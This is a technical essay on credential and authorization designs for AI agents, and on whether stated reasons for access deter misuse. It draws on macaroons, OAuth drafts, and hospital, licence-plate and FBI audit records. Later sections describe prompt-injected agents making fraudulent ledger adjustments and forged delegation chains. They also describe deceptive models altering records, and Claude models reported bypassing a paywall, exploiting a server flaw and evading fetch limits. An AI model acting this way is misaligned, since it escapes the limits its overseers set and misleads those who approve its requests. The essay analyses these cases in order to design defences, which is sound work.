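| Accounting system | An identifier | s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Broker | "Third-quarter invoices only" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first condition) |
| Broker | "Adjustments under $500" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second condition) |
| Invoice agent | "Before 3 pm today" | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, third condition) |

Only the accounting system knows K. Each signature serves as the key for the next, and the macaroon contains the identifier, the text of the conditions and only the latest signature. When the helper sends a request, the accounting system starts from K, recalculates the chain and checks that it ends in s₃. It then checks the request against every condition.

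The helper can add a fourth condition by using s₃ as a key. It would need s₂ to remove the time limit, and it can't work out s₂ from s₃. It also can't change $500 to $50,000, because that would change s₂ and therefore s₃. Adding "adjustments under $50,000" as a new condition wouldn't raise the limit, since all the conditions must hold.

A condition restricts only those who receive the macaroon after the condition is added. The invoice agent still has s₂, so it can ignore the 3 pm limit. For the same reason, the broker has to keep s₀ away from the agent. A thief can use a stolen macaroon within its conditions, although one of those conditions could restrict it to a single network address.

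Macaroons are fast to compute. On Birgisson and colleagues' test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA signature, the public-key equivalent, took 458. But only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires the key K, and anyone with K could forge one. Madden (2024) cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

### Testing "only for reconciliation"

Birgisson and colleagues list purpose among the things a caveat can restrict, so the broker could add "only for reconciliation". The accounting system would then have to check that condition on each request, but a request contains only an operation, a record, an amount and a time. Under the macaroon rules, a condition passes only if the service has established that it holds, so a service that cannot test this one should refuse every request. A developer might get around that by letting the agent state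 its purpose with each call, but an agent researching prices would then write "reconciliation" and pass the check.

A third-party caveat offers a partial solution by having another system confirm the condition. The broker could require the company's task system to confirm that a particular reconciliation task is open:

1. The broker chooses a new secret key. It encrypts the key and the condition for the task system, encrypts the key again for the accounting system, and adds both to the macaroon.
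2. The agent sends the first encrypted part to the task system.
3. If the task is open, the task system returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of signatures starts from the new key. It can add conditions of its own, such as an expiry in two minutes.
4. The agent's software ties the discharge to the original macaroon, so that another service receiving it can't reuse it.
5. The accounting system decrypts its copy of the key and checks the discharge.

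The accounting system needs no connection to the task system, but the broker has to trust the task system's response. The encryption also has to detect tampering. Birgisson and colleagues credit this requirement to the security proofs in López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013). The discharge shows that someone opened a reconciliation task and hasn't closed it, but an agent could still read the same invoices for another reason while the task is open.

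### Decisions that continue during use

The $500 condition applies to each request separately, so eighty adjustments of $499 would all pass. To stop them, the accounting system has to keep track of earlier adjustments. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes a general model for this, usage control. Traditional access control mostly checks permission once, before access begins, while usage control can also check it during access, and using a resource can change the facts that the next decision depends on.

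| Kind of rule | What it tests | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Facts about the requester and the data | The agent's adjustments total no more than $5,000 |
| Obligation | Something the requester must do before or during use | The agent names the matching invoice before posting |
| Condition | The surroundings | The company isn't dealing with a security alert |

The running total is a mutable attribute in Park and Sandhu's terms, because the agent's own activity changes it. After ten adjustments of $499 the total is $4,990, and the system refuses the eleventh. Park and Sandhu give the example of a prepaid account whose balance the system reduces during use, so that a customer can't overspend in one long session. An obligation can also continue throughout a session, as when a service requires users to keep watching advertisements while logged in. The company could similarly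 require the agent's session to be logged and end it if logging stopped.

This requires the service to get the total from a trusted source and update it securely. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies concurrency as one of the difficulties in defining how such a system should behave. Suppose the agent has posted nine adjustments totaling $4,491 and sends two more at the same moment. Each alone would bring the total to $4,990, so if the system checks both before recording either, it accepts both and the total reaches $5,489.

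Continuous checks can stop an agent from reading a secret again, but they can't remove what it has already read. Park and Sandhu want control to persist after data leaves the server, which requires a trusted monitor on the recipient's machine. For an agent, that monitor would be the software that runs it and carries its messages. A company might control that software for its own agent but not for a supplier's.

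### Passing work to another agent

Park and Sandhu leave delegation for later work. OAuth has had a standard for it, Token Exchange, since 2020. An agent gives a server one token and receives another for the next step. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for the user, so the agent doesn't have to pose as the user. If a second agent joins, the token lists it as the current actor and nests the first agent's name inside that entry. In the invoice task, the tokens would look like this, following the pattern in *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (Barney, Pioli and Watson, 2026).

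| Call | User | Actor chain |
|---|---|---|
| The employee starts the task | Employee | None |
| The invoice agent calls a matching agent | Employee | Invoice agent |
| The matching agent calls the accounting system | Employee | Matching agent (invoice agent) |

The last token shows an auditor who passed the work to whom, but not why. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, objects that the standard treats the chain of nested names as "informational only" and doesn't stop an agent from getting more access than the one before it. Barney and colleagues add that limit in their own proposal.

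The chain can also be false. Sweeney describes a weakness disclosed to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. An agent requesting an exchange can present one token for the user and another for the actor, and the standard lets a compromised agent take them from different tasks. If the matching agent were compromised while also working on a salary review for the head of personnel, it might combine the head of personnel's token with the invoice agent's and receive a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened.

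To prevent this, Sweeney has the server sign a receipt for every handover. The receipt names the old and new tokens, both agents and the permissions passed on. A service can follow the receipts back to the user's original consent. An agent in this design has to contact the server each time it delegates, unlike the holder of a macaroon.

### What a transaction token carries

A request to a company often passes through several internal systems. If the gateway that receives the agent's access token forwards it to all of them, any compromised system can reuse the token elsewhere. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the gateway instead exchanges the access token for one that describes a single transaction. Each internal system checks this new token and passes it on unchanged.

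Their proposal has more backing than the individual drafts on brokers and missions. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. The current version, 11, is dated July 30.

| Part of the token | Value for one adjustment |
|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | A unique number |
| Subject | The employee |
| Scope | Posting ledger adjustments |
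| Transaction details | $120 against invoice 1182 |
| Request context | The caller's network address and login method |
| Requesting system | The company's gateway |
| Validity | Inside this company only, for a few minutes |

The transaction details in the token do the most to keep a limit attached. If an attacker who controls a system between the gateway and the ledger changes $120 to $40,000, the change invalidates the signature. But the details come from the original call, so a hijacked agent that requests $40,000 at the start gets a token for $40,000 unless the issuing service's own policy prevents it.

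Tulshibagwale and colleagues define the scope as the purpose of the transaction, stated as narrowly as possible. Their example for an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares is "trade.stocks", which describes a kind of action more than a reason for it. A company could define narrower scopes, but under their draft each receiving system decides what a scope permits.

Receiving systems must ignore any field they don't understand. This makes new fields easier to introduce, but a company that added its own "reconciliation only" field couldn't rely on older systems to enforce it. Macaroons and McGuinness's missions are safer because an unrecognized limit blocks the request.

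An attacker who copies a transaction token can reuse it until it expires. A system can prevent this by recording each transaction identifier and refusing repeats, but that's difficult if several copies of the system run without shared memory. The token also works only within the company's trust domain, the group of systems that follow the same security rules. If the agent has to call a supplier, the company needs a separate way to send the token's details there. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses the actor field from Token Exchange to record which agent is involved.

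### What a hash of the instruction proves

None of these tokens has to contain the user's original words. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, an individual draft that expired in September, adds a hash of them:

h = SHA-256(original instruction)

The issuer calculates h when the employee starts the task. Every credential that the invoice agent passes to a helper, or that the helper passes on, must contain the same h. Permissions can only narrow along the chain, which can have at most ten handovers.

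If an auditor has the employee's exact words, a matching hash shows that the issuer tied this credential to those words and that nobody has substituted another instruction since. As with Hartman's envelopes, someone has to keep the original text, because the auditor can't check the hash without it.

The issuer links the instruction to the employee. The hash doesn't prove that link, or show that a particular call serves the instruction. An agent that follows a hidden command to post a fraudulent adjustment sends the same hash h. Yakung acknowledges that the hash doesn't stop a compromised agent from misusing a legitimate credential, and presents it as a way to detect misuse afterwards. Someone still has to compare the instruction with what the agent did, because the hash matches whether or not the agent misused the credential.

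*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) proposes hashing the agent's next call instead. The agent declares a tool, its inputs and a target, and the issuer puts a hash of all three into a token that lasts for seconds. A checkpoint in front of the accounting system recalculates the hash from the actual call and refuses the call if the hashes differ.

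| What happens | Hash of the instruction | Hash of the call |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares and posts a $120 adjustment | Matches | Matches |
| An attacker hijacks the agent after it gets the token and tries to post $40,000 | Matches | Differs, so the checkpoint refuses |
| An attacker hijacks the agent earlier, and it declares and posts a fraudulent $499 adjustment | Matches | Matches |
| Someone alters the instruction in the company's records | Differs | Matches |

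Hashing the call is much more useful for enforcement, but it holds the agent only to what it declared a few seconds earlier. Coetzee accepts that the token can't stop an agent from doing something harmful that it has permission to do. The issuer and the checkpoint also have to format the call identically before hashing it. Coetzee considers a formatting mismatch the most likely serious risk, because it could let an attacker bypass the check completely.

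The two hashes complement each other because checking the hash of the call can stop a substitution immediately, while an investigator can use the instruction to judge whether the declared call made sense.

### How long access survives revocation

The company may discover the fraud and revoke the agent's access. But if the accounting system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the agent can keep using its current token until it expires. The same is true after someone revokes one of McGuinness's missions.

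| Time that access can continue | One-minute token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| On average, if revocation comes at a random point in the token's life | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| At most | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| At most, if the service accepts tokens up to a minute late | 2 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |
| At most, if the gateway gets a six-minute transaction token just before expiry | 7 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |

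Yakung suggests the extra minute in the third row because computers' clocks differ slightly, and allows up to five minutes. The sample token in Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft lasts six minutes. It covers only one transaction, and the service that issues it can avoid the extra delay by first checking whether the company has revoked the access token, though the draft makes this check optional.

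At one $499 adjustment per second, an agent could post $29,940 in a minute and almost $1.8 million in an hour. One-minute tokens are therefore better than one-hour tokens for an agent that can post to a ledger, although they require 60 times as many renewals. Yakung's default token lifetime is an hour and the maximum is a day, while Sweeney recommends 15 minutes.

Yakung also requires that a helper's token expire no later than the token it came from. Revoking the original token doesn't change the expiry time already written into the helper's token, so a service that never looks up revocations will accept the helper's token until it expires. Yakung wrongly claims that revocation ends the helper's access even without a lookup. Its separate rule that services must check a list of revoked tokens fixes this.

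Checking on every call makes revocation take effect faster, but the agents then depend on the check being available. Sweeney routes each call through a server that must stop a revoked token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. If that server fails, the agents stop. Coetzee has services consult a stored copy of the revocation list, so the delay depends on the copy's age, and services without a valid copy must refuse requests. With macaroons, the accounting system can delete K from its own database, which immediately disables every macaroon that started from K, including any that honest helpers hold.

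### Permissions that are harmful in combination

Agents can do damage even when each one stays within its permissions. Suppose the invoice agent may read suppliers' bank details, and a correspondence agent may send email outside the company. Both permissions are reasonable, but if the first agent passes what it read to the second, the bank details can leave the company. Attenuation doesn't help, because neither agent has more access than the company approved.

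Usage control can express a rule against this. Park and Sandhu mention the Chinese Wall, a policy under which reading one company's confidential data blocks access to a competitor's. A similar rule could withdraw access to external email once any agent working on a task has read bank details. The agents would have to share one log for the whole task. If each had its own, the rule wouldn't stop the correspondence agent from sending email, because its log would show that it never opened a bank record.

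Barney and colleagues propose a monitor beside each agent that checks outgoing calls. If a client joins a session, the monitor removes the agent's tools for any data the client has no right to see. They also want companies to specify an "inference boundary", meaning the conclusions an agent may or may not draw by combining permitted sources. This is much harder to enforce, because an agent that has read a supplier's prices and its delivery problems can combine them without making another call, and the monitor would have to detect the result in what the agent later writes.

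### One task identifier in every log

To apply a rule to a whole task, systems need to know which requests belong to it. A shared identifier links those requests, and an auditor can search for it in every system's log to reconstruct what happened. Tulshibagwale and colleagues include the transaction identifier partly to support such audits. They forbid systems to log complete tokens, which a thief could reuse, but allow them to log either a hash of the token or the token's contents without the signature.

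A shared identifier is mostly an advantage inside one company, but between companies it lets services combine what they know about a person. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip for medical treatment, and the agent contacts an airline, a hotel and a clinic. Under Yakung's draft, all three would receive the same task number, user identifier and hash of the instruction. The airline and the clinic could match their records without seeing the instruction. They might also recover the instruction by hashing likely sentences until one matched, since people often phrase simple requests in similar ways.

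Coetzee replaces the user's name with a coded value that contains no personal information. The issuer can change this value for each new root credential, which makes it harder to link one task to the next. But the value must stay the same throughout a chain, so services that receive the same chain can still link their records.

Macaroons can reveal less. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, a login service confirms that a user is Bob, and the storage service accepts the confirmation without learning his name. For the medical trip, an issuer could give the airline, the hotel and the clinic different task numbers and keep the list that connects them. An auditor would then need the issuer's help to follow the task between companies, and the issuer would know about all three bookings.

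## What happened when people had to give a reason

An auditor can follow one task identifier through every log and still not know why anyone wanted the data. The obvious remedy is to ask for a reason, as hospitals, police forces and the FBI have done with their staff for years. Having to give a reason might deter people from looking at records out of curiosity, make misuse easier to find afterwards, or stop someone who is determined to misuse the data, and each of these effects needs its own evidence.

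### Hospital exceptions that became routine

Hospitals can't make their access rules very strict, because a doctor may suddenly need the record of a patient they weren't expected to treat. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that clinicians must be able to bypass access control in emergencies and other unexpected situations. Some hospitals therefore let staff override the usual rules by giving a reason, and log each override for review.

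Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Having to give a reason evidently didn't limit overrides to exceptional cases. The usual rules may not have fitted the staff's work, so frequent overrides don't necessarily mean they were snooping. Røstad later concluded in a thesis that access control should follow the process of caring for a patient. The need to give a reason may still have deterred some people, since logs don't record decisions not to look.

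Heavy use makes the overrides hard to review. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated the work of auditing them and concluded that a large hospital couldn't check them all, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. A company that sent every unusual agent request down an exceptional route could have the same problem sooner, since agents can make requests much faster than nurses can.

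### Working out the reason from other records

A reviewer can find out why an employee opened a record without relying on what the employee wrote. An ordinary log shows who opened a patient's record but not why, so the software described in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) looks for the reason in the hospital's other data. If the patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, the appointment explains the access. The software applies many such patterns to the log. It also learns which employees work together, which can explain why a nurse on the doctor's team opened the same record.

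Fabbri and LeFevre could explain more than 94% of accesses in hospital logs. A hospital with a million accesses a month would still have up to 60,000 to review. In a later Internet2 presentation, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), Fabbri advertised filtering out 95–99%, which would leave 10,000 to 50,000. Fabbri also used a slide to promote a company set up to sell the software, which is a reason for some caution about the higher figures.

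These percentages measure how many accesses have an available innocent explanation, not how many were innocent. A doctor with an appointment might read an unrelated psychiatric note out of curiosity, and the appointment would explain that too. A clerk covering for a sick colleague might have no matching record and look suspicious. The planning test of Tschantz and colleagues has a similar limit, since it can only show that an action possibly served a purpose. But a snooper can't improve a record-based explanation by wording it better. They would have to change the hospital's records, for example by adding a false appointment.

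### Reasons for licence plate searches

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates, and police forces across the United States can search one another's cameras through its network. The system prompts officers to enter a reason, a case number or both. Campaigners and journalists have obtained the logs through public records requests, giving outsiders a rare chance to read millions of stated reasons.

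Many of those reasons give almost no information. Maass, an investigator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Wisconsin Examiner about one set of 11.4 million searches made over six months. About 14.5% of them (some 1.65 million) gave only the word "investigation" as the reason, and another 22,743 gave only dots. One officer in Waukesha, Wisconsin, had made nearly 400 searches with "." as the reason. His department could have found the problem earlier by reading the log, but it gave him extra training only after the newspaper asked about him.

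Flock also tried to use the stated reason to decide whether to allow a search. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of South Dakota, Flock introduced a tool in June 2025 that was supposed to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in states that forbid sharing such data. Officers soon found that the tool would approve a search if they entered "investigation", or even "hehehe", as the reason.

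The same field still exposed many questionable searches, because many officers wrote down what they were doing. EFF analysed more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, and found hundreds related to political demonstrations. In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. EFF also reported that school police in Buford, Georgia, said they were checking where pupils lived in more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026, over half of all their searches.

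Two members of Congress opened an investigation into Flock, and the Illinois Secretary of State began an audit after EFF published its research. But reviewers could find these searches only because the officers had entered their real reasons. Some officers may have seen nothing wrong with the searches, and school officials in Buford still defend the residency checks. If an officer searching for a protester had entered "investigation", the search would be hidden among 1.65 million others. The ACLU of Oregon points out that Flock has no way to ensure that the reasons are accurate. The searches EFF found are therefore a minimum, and the logs can't be used to estimate how many more there were.

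### From a sentence to a menu

In December 2025, Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from a menu and made the written reason optional, according to Have I Been Flocked, a site that campaigns against the company. The menu gets rid of meaningless entries such as dots and "hehehe" and makes searches easier to count, but it also removes much of the detail that had exposed misuse. An officer who once typed a slur or "residency verification" can now pick a category and leave the text box empty.

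Reviewers lost other information at the same time. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police reply saying that, from December 11, the logs shared across the network no longer include officers' names or licence plates. The reply cites officer safety and active investigations. Without names, a reviewer at another force can't see that one officer made 400 searches with no proper reason.

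Flock had a problem with sensitive text in its logs. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* describes how a report on a fatal hit-and-run became public because someone had pasted it into a case number field. Credential brokers that log free-text reasons run the same risk, particularly if agents copy text from the documents they are working on.

### FBI searches for Americans

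The FBI moved in the opposite direction, from a menu of reasons to free text. Its rules cover data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages to and from Americans, without an individual court order. FBI staff may search for an American's name, phone number or email address if they are looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting they will find it, and keep the search narrow. The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

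The fullest account is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In 2018, the court that supervises the programme objected that the FBI, unlike the CIA and two other agencies, didn't make staff write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI then introduced the requirement in stages, alongside many other changes.

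| Year | Rule about reasons | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff must give a reason before seeing the results, and can choose one from a menu | New guidance and training |
| 2021 | Staff must write the reason in their own words | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in; a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | No change | Annual online training; prior approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups |
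| 2023 | Staff must write the reason before running the search | Penalties for repeated negligence; a lawyer must approve every batch |
| 2024 | Congress puts the requirement into law | Prior approval for every search for an American; the Justice Department audits them all |

Choosing a reason from a menu didn't prevent serious violations. In 2020 and 2021, the Justice Department was still reporting improper searches, including a batch covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021, the court questioned whether picking an option from a list counted as the written statement of facts that the rules required. Free-text reasons could also be skipped. Some staff had found ways to open the results without entering one, so in 2023 the FBI started requiring the reason before the search.

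### What the yearly counts can show

The official counts fell sharply. The first five figures below appear in the Inspector General's review, and the last comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
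| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A change to the FBI's search defaults explains the fall better than the written reason does. Staff already had to give a reason in 2021, yet the count more than tripled that year, mostly because of large batches of searches for one investigation into foreign hackers. It then fell by 96%. In the summer of 2021, the FBI changed its systems to leave out Section 702 data by default, and that autumn it introduced free-text reasons. The court looked at the three months after the default changed and called that change the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. Before then, many staff had been searching this data without meaning to.

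The FBI's counting method also exaggerates the change. If a batch of 50 searches includes one American, ODNI reports all 50 as searches for Americans. Limiting batches therefore reduces the total by more than the number of Americans affected.

The 90% fall in 2024 coincided with the new law, which required approval for each search. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that writing a reason, completing the approval form, repeated audits and fear of what some called "FISA jail" might be discouraging staff from searching. They were mostly passing on what they had heard, and none of those who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. Several witnesses worried that the FBI was now missing real threats. If the paperwork does deter people, it may deter proper searches as well as improper ones.

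### Fewer errors, with a gap in the records

The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks written reasons probably helped by making staff think through the standard before searching, but acknowledges that nobody can isolate their effect.

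Another comparison in the same review suggests caution. Staff generally don't have to write a reason when they search for a foreigner. Officials checked 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners and found 98.6% compliant, the same rate as for the 9,089 searches for Americans, which required a written reason. The comparison isn't a fair test, because searches for Americans have to meet more requirements and so can fail in more ways. Still, staff with the same training made few errors without having to write a reason.

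The reasons are more clearly useful to auditors. Reviewers often ask about a search weeks or months later, when the person who ran it may have forgotten why if they wrote nothing down. At least one FBI office has required written reasons for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, and its staff told the Inspector General that they valued having a record to protect them.

But an auditor can review only what the system records. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff narrow their results to one participant in a conversation, who might be an American. The lawyers decided that each use was a new search, but the system hadn't recorded those uses or asked for a reason, so nobody could check them. The department argued that most had probably been proper, since the filter only narrowed a search staff had already run. The Brennan Center, a legal policy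 institute, responds that the reported improvement can't be taken at face value.

The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites an oversight report confirming that the system now records and restricts the filter's use. The court objected to agencies' filtering tools again in March 2026, according to The American Prospect (2026), which recounts reporting in *The New York Times*. A credential broker has the same kind of gap if it asks for a reason when it releases a key but doesn't see the later calls.

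### What carries over to software agents

Even for people, the evidence that having to give a reason deters casual access is weak. Any effect probably comes from the effort of writing the reason and from attaching a name to the request. An agent can write a fluent, specific reason for each of a thousand requests with almost no effort, and it has no career to protect. The effect may also weaken for FBI staff, because developers of a training tool there were exploring machine learning to help people write acceptable justifications, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. If software drafts the reason, a good one no longer shows that the person thought about the search. An employee who starts an agent's task might still be more careful if the request carries their name.

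Of the possible benefits of asking for a reason, help with detecting misuse later has the best support, from both the Flock logs and the FBI audits. But much of that detection depended on human habits. Officers wrote candid reasons that exposed their misuse, and a row of dots at least identified someone who wasn't taking the question seriously. An agent following an injected instruction is more likely to write "reconciling third-quarter invoices", as an honest agent on the same job would. Fabbri and LeFevre's approach should transfer better because it doesn't use the requester's stated reason. For the invoice agent, an unexplained payment in the ledger could justify a payroll request as an appointment justifies opening a patient's record. An auditor could start with the payroll requests that had no such payment.

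That audit should also cover refused requests. A former deputy director of the FBI told the Inspector General that he had turned down several especially sensitive searches, but the FBI had kept no record of them. The Inspector General recommended keeping one, and the FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. A run of refusals could be the earliest sign that something has gone wrong with an agent.

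None of these cases shows that requiring a reason stops someone determined to misuse their access. That would be hard to show, because a good liar looks like an honest user in the log. The limited evidence suggests that it doesn't. Before 2024, FBI staff sometimes needed a court order to read the results of a search made only for evidence of a crime, but the FBI never asked for one. When the Justice Department reported that staff had made no such searches for Americans in three months, the court said this "strains credulity". Some staff may have misunderstood the categories, but people also have little reason to choose a purpose that creates an obstacle, and an attacker who controls an agent has even less.

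The FBI's most effective changes worked whether or not people were honest. Leaving sensitive data out of searches by default prevented accidental searches of it, and requiring approval for batches stopped one bad decision from producing thousands of violations. Officials had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches run between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI required a lawyer's approval for every batch in September 2023, they found two that failed the legal standard. Both measures suit agents well. For example, a company could require a person's approval before an agent repeats one action hundreds of times.

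## Whether a stated reason should decide access

An attacker who controls an agent can give as good a reason as an honest user, yet some designs let the reason affect whether the agent gets a credential. Hartman forbids the broker's policy decision point from evaluating an agent's justification. In Hardt's AAuth, a server or a person compares each request with a plain-language mission and can also consider the agent's explanation. As a compromise, McGuinness lets the task description shape the list of permissions, but a person approves that list before the server issues any token, and no later explanation can add to it.

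### Hartman's claim that no risk remains

Hartman's threat model includes an agent that words its justification to win approval. Hartman rates this threat as medium and lists the remaining risk as "None if implementations adhere to specification", because the policy decision point never uses the justification.

This is right for tier 1 requests, which software approves on its own. But a person who sees the justification decides tier 2 requests. Suppose the invoice agent asks for the payroll key and writes that it needs to check whether one payment went to a contractor. The approver can't tell whether this is true, but will probably find the request more acceptable than one with no explanation. The security key in tier 3 doesn't solve this, since it proves only who approved the request.

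Hartman nearly concedes the point by rating approval fatigue as a high threat that the draft's remedies can't eliminate. The "none" should therefore cover only automatic approvals. Hiding the agent's stated reason from approvers would remove its influence, but they would then know less about an unusual request. It would be better to show the reason, marked as the agent's unverified claim, beside facts that the broker has checked.

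The stated reason could also affect the broker's alarms. Hartman wants the broker to watch for requests where the agent's identity doesn't match the context of its task, and lets it revoke tokens when it detects something abnormal. The draft doesn't specify where that context comes from. If the monitoring software takes the context from the agent's description, a false description could prevent an alarm.

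### How much a plausible reason is worth

A reason is useful evidence only if it accompanies good requests much more often than bad ones. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests for secrets and 1% of them are bad. Agents can nearly always produce a plausible reason, so suppose 95% of the bad requests and 99% of the good ones include one.

The company also has a task system in which employees open tickets, and agents can't create or edit them. Assume 5% of the bad requests and 90% of the good ones match a ticket. These numbers are all invented, but they show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ.

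| What the broker finds | Bad requests | Good requests | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| A plausible reason | 95 | 9,801 | 0.96% |
| No plausible reason | 5 | 99 | 4.8% |
| A matching ticket | 5 | 8,910 | 0.06% |
| No matching ticket | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | good)

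The odds that a request is bad start at 1 to 99. A plausible reason multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, which makes them about 1 to 103. A matching ticket alone multiplies the starting odds by 0.05/0.90, or one eighteenth, which makes them 1 to 1,782.

A missing or implausible reason is more informative, because it raises the odds that a request is bad about fivefold. But refusing all such requests would stop only five of the 100 bad ones, along with 99 good ones. Refusing every request without a ticket would stop 95 bad requests and 990 good ones. The company would do better to send those 1,085 requests to a person, because refusing them all would disrupt a lot of honest work.

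The ticket is strong evidence only because it rarely matches a bad request. If agents could open their own tickets, a hijacked agent could produce a ticket as easily as a reason. Vague tickets are also weak evidence. An injected instruction usually reaches the invoice agent while a real reconciliation is open, so a ticket for "third-quarter invoices" might match half of the bad requests. A match would then raise the odds that a request is legitimate by a factor of only 1.8. To be stronger evidence, the ticket has to name the system and records the task needs.

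Hartman's draft doesn't use this evidence, because a task number isn't grounds for approval under its rules. AAuth could make more use of it. The approved mission is a record that the agent can't rewrite, and comparing a request with that record is more useful than judging the agent's latest explanation. Hardt's April draft also sketches a link to a ticketing system, which could end a mission when its ticket closes.

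### Mistaken, misled and deceptive agents

Whether a reason helps also depends on what has gone wrong.

| The agent | Its stated reason | Does judging the reason help? | Does a matching ticket help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is mistaken | Sincere | Often, if the reason doesn't fit the request | Yes, if the ticket names the right records |
| Follows an injected instruction | Possibly the attacker's words | Only if the reason is careless | Yes, unless the request fits the open task |
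| Is deceptive | False | Rarely | Yes, if the agent can't alter the ticket |
| Has a true purpose but uses unauthorized means | True | No | No, because the task is real |

Hardt's side is strongest when the agent is mistaken. Suppose the invoice agent asks for the payroll key to look up a supplier's address. Payroll holds employees' details, so anyone who reads the reason can see the error. Hartman's software would miss it if company policy sometimes allows the agent into payroll. But some mistakes affect both the reason and the request. If the agent wrongly thinks its task covers the second quarter, it will request that quarter's invoices and explain that it is reconciling that quarter. Only the employee's original request or a ticket would reveal the mistake.

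An agent's stated reason may come from an attacker through prompt injection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests several ways of asking people to approve an agent's actions. In one scenario, the agent saves something to its memory and claims that a user asked for it. The attack succeeded under every design because the policy let such actions through without approval. The paper concludes that an agent's own account of where a call came from isn't a reliable basis for skipping approval.

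Another attack in the same tests split a payment into small pieces. It always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total and never when the policy had one. The same kind of limit would stop the invoice agent's eighty adjustments of $499, whatever reason the agent gave for each.

A deceptive agent pursues its own aim and hides it. In case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. An agent capable of this could also write a false reason. The altered records are a bigger concern for a broker, because an agent might alter tickets too. The company has to keep the tickets and the log where the agent can't change them, or it loses the eighteenfold improvement.

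### A true purpose and unauthorized means

An agent can also tell the truth about its purpose and pursue it in a way that nobody allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from October 9, describes four kinds of behavior by the company's Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
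- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence. Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

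Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested a token to query a dashboard whose data normally costs a fee. It obtained aggregate vote counts and didn't access or change any voter registration records. If a broker had asked why Claude wanted the token, "to collect vote counts for my task" would presumably have been a true answer, and it could also have matched a ticket for the task. The problem was Claude's method rather than its purpose, because nobody had authorized it to get the data without paying.

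A company's broker might never receive such a request, because it guards the company's own secrets, not tokens from an outside website. Exploiting a software flaw may not require a credential. These cases call for limits on what the agent can do, such as a list of permitted websites, enforced by software outside the agent.

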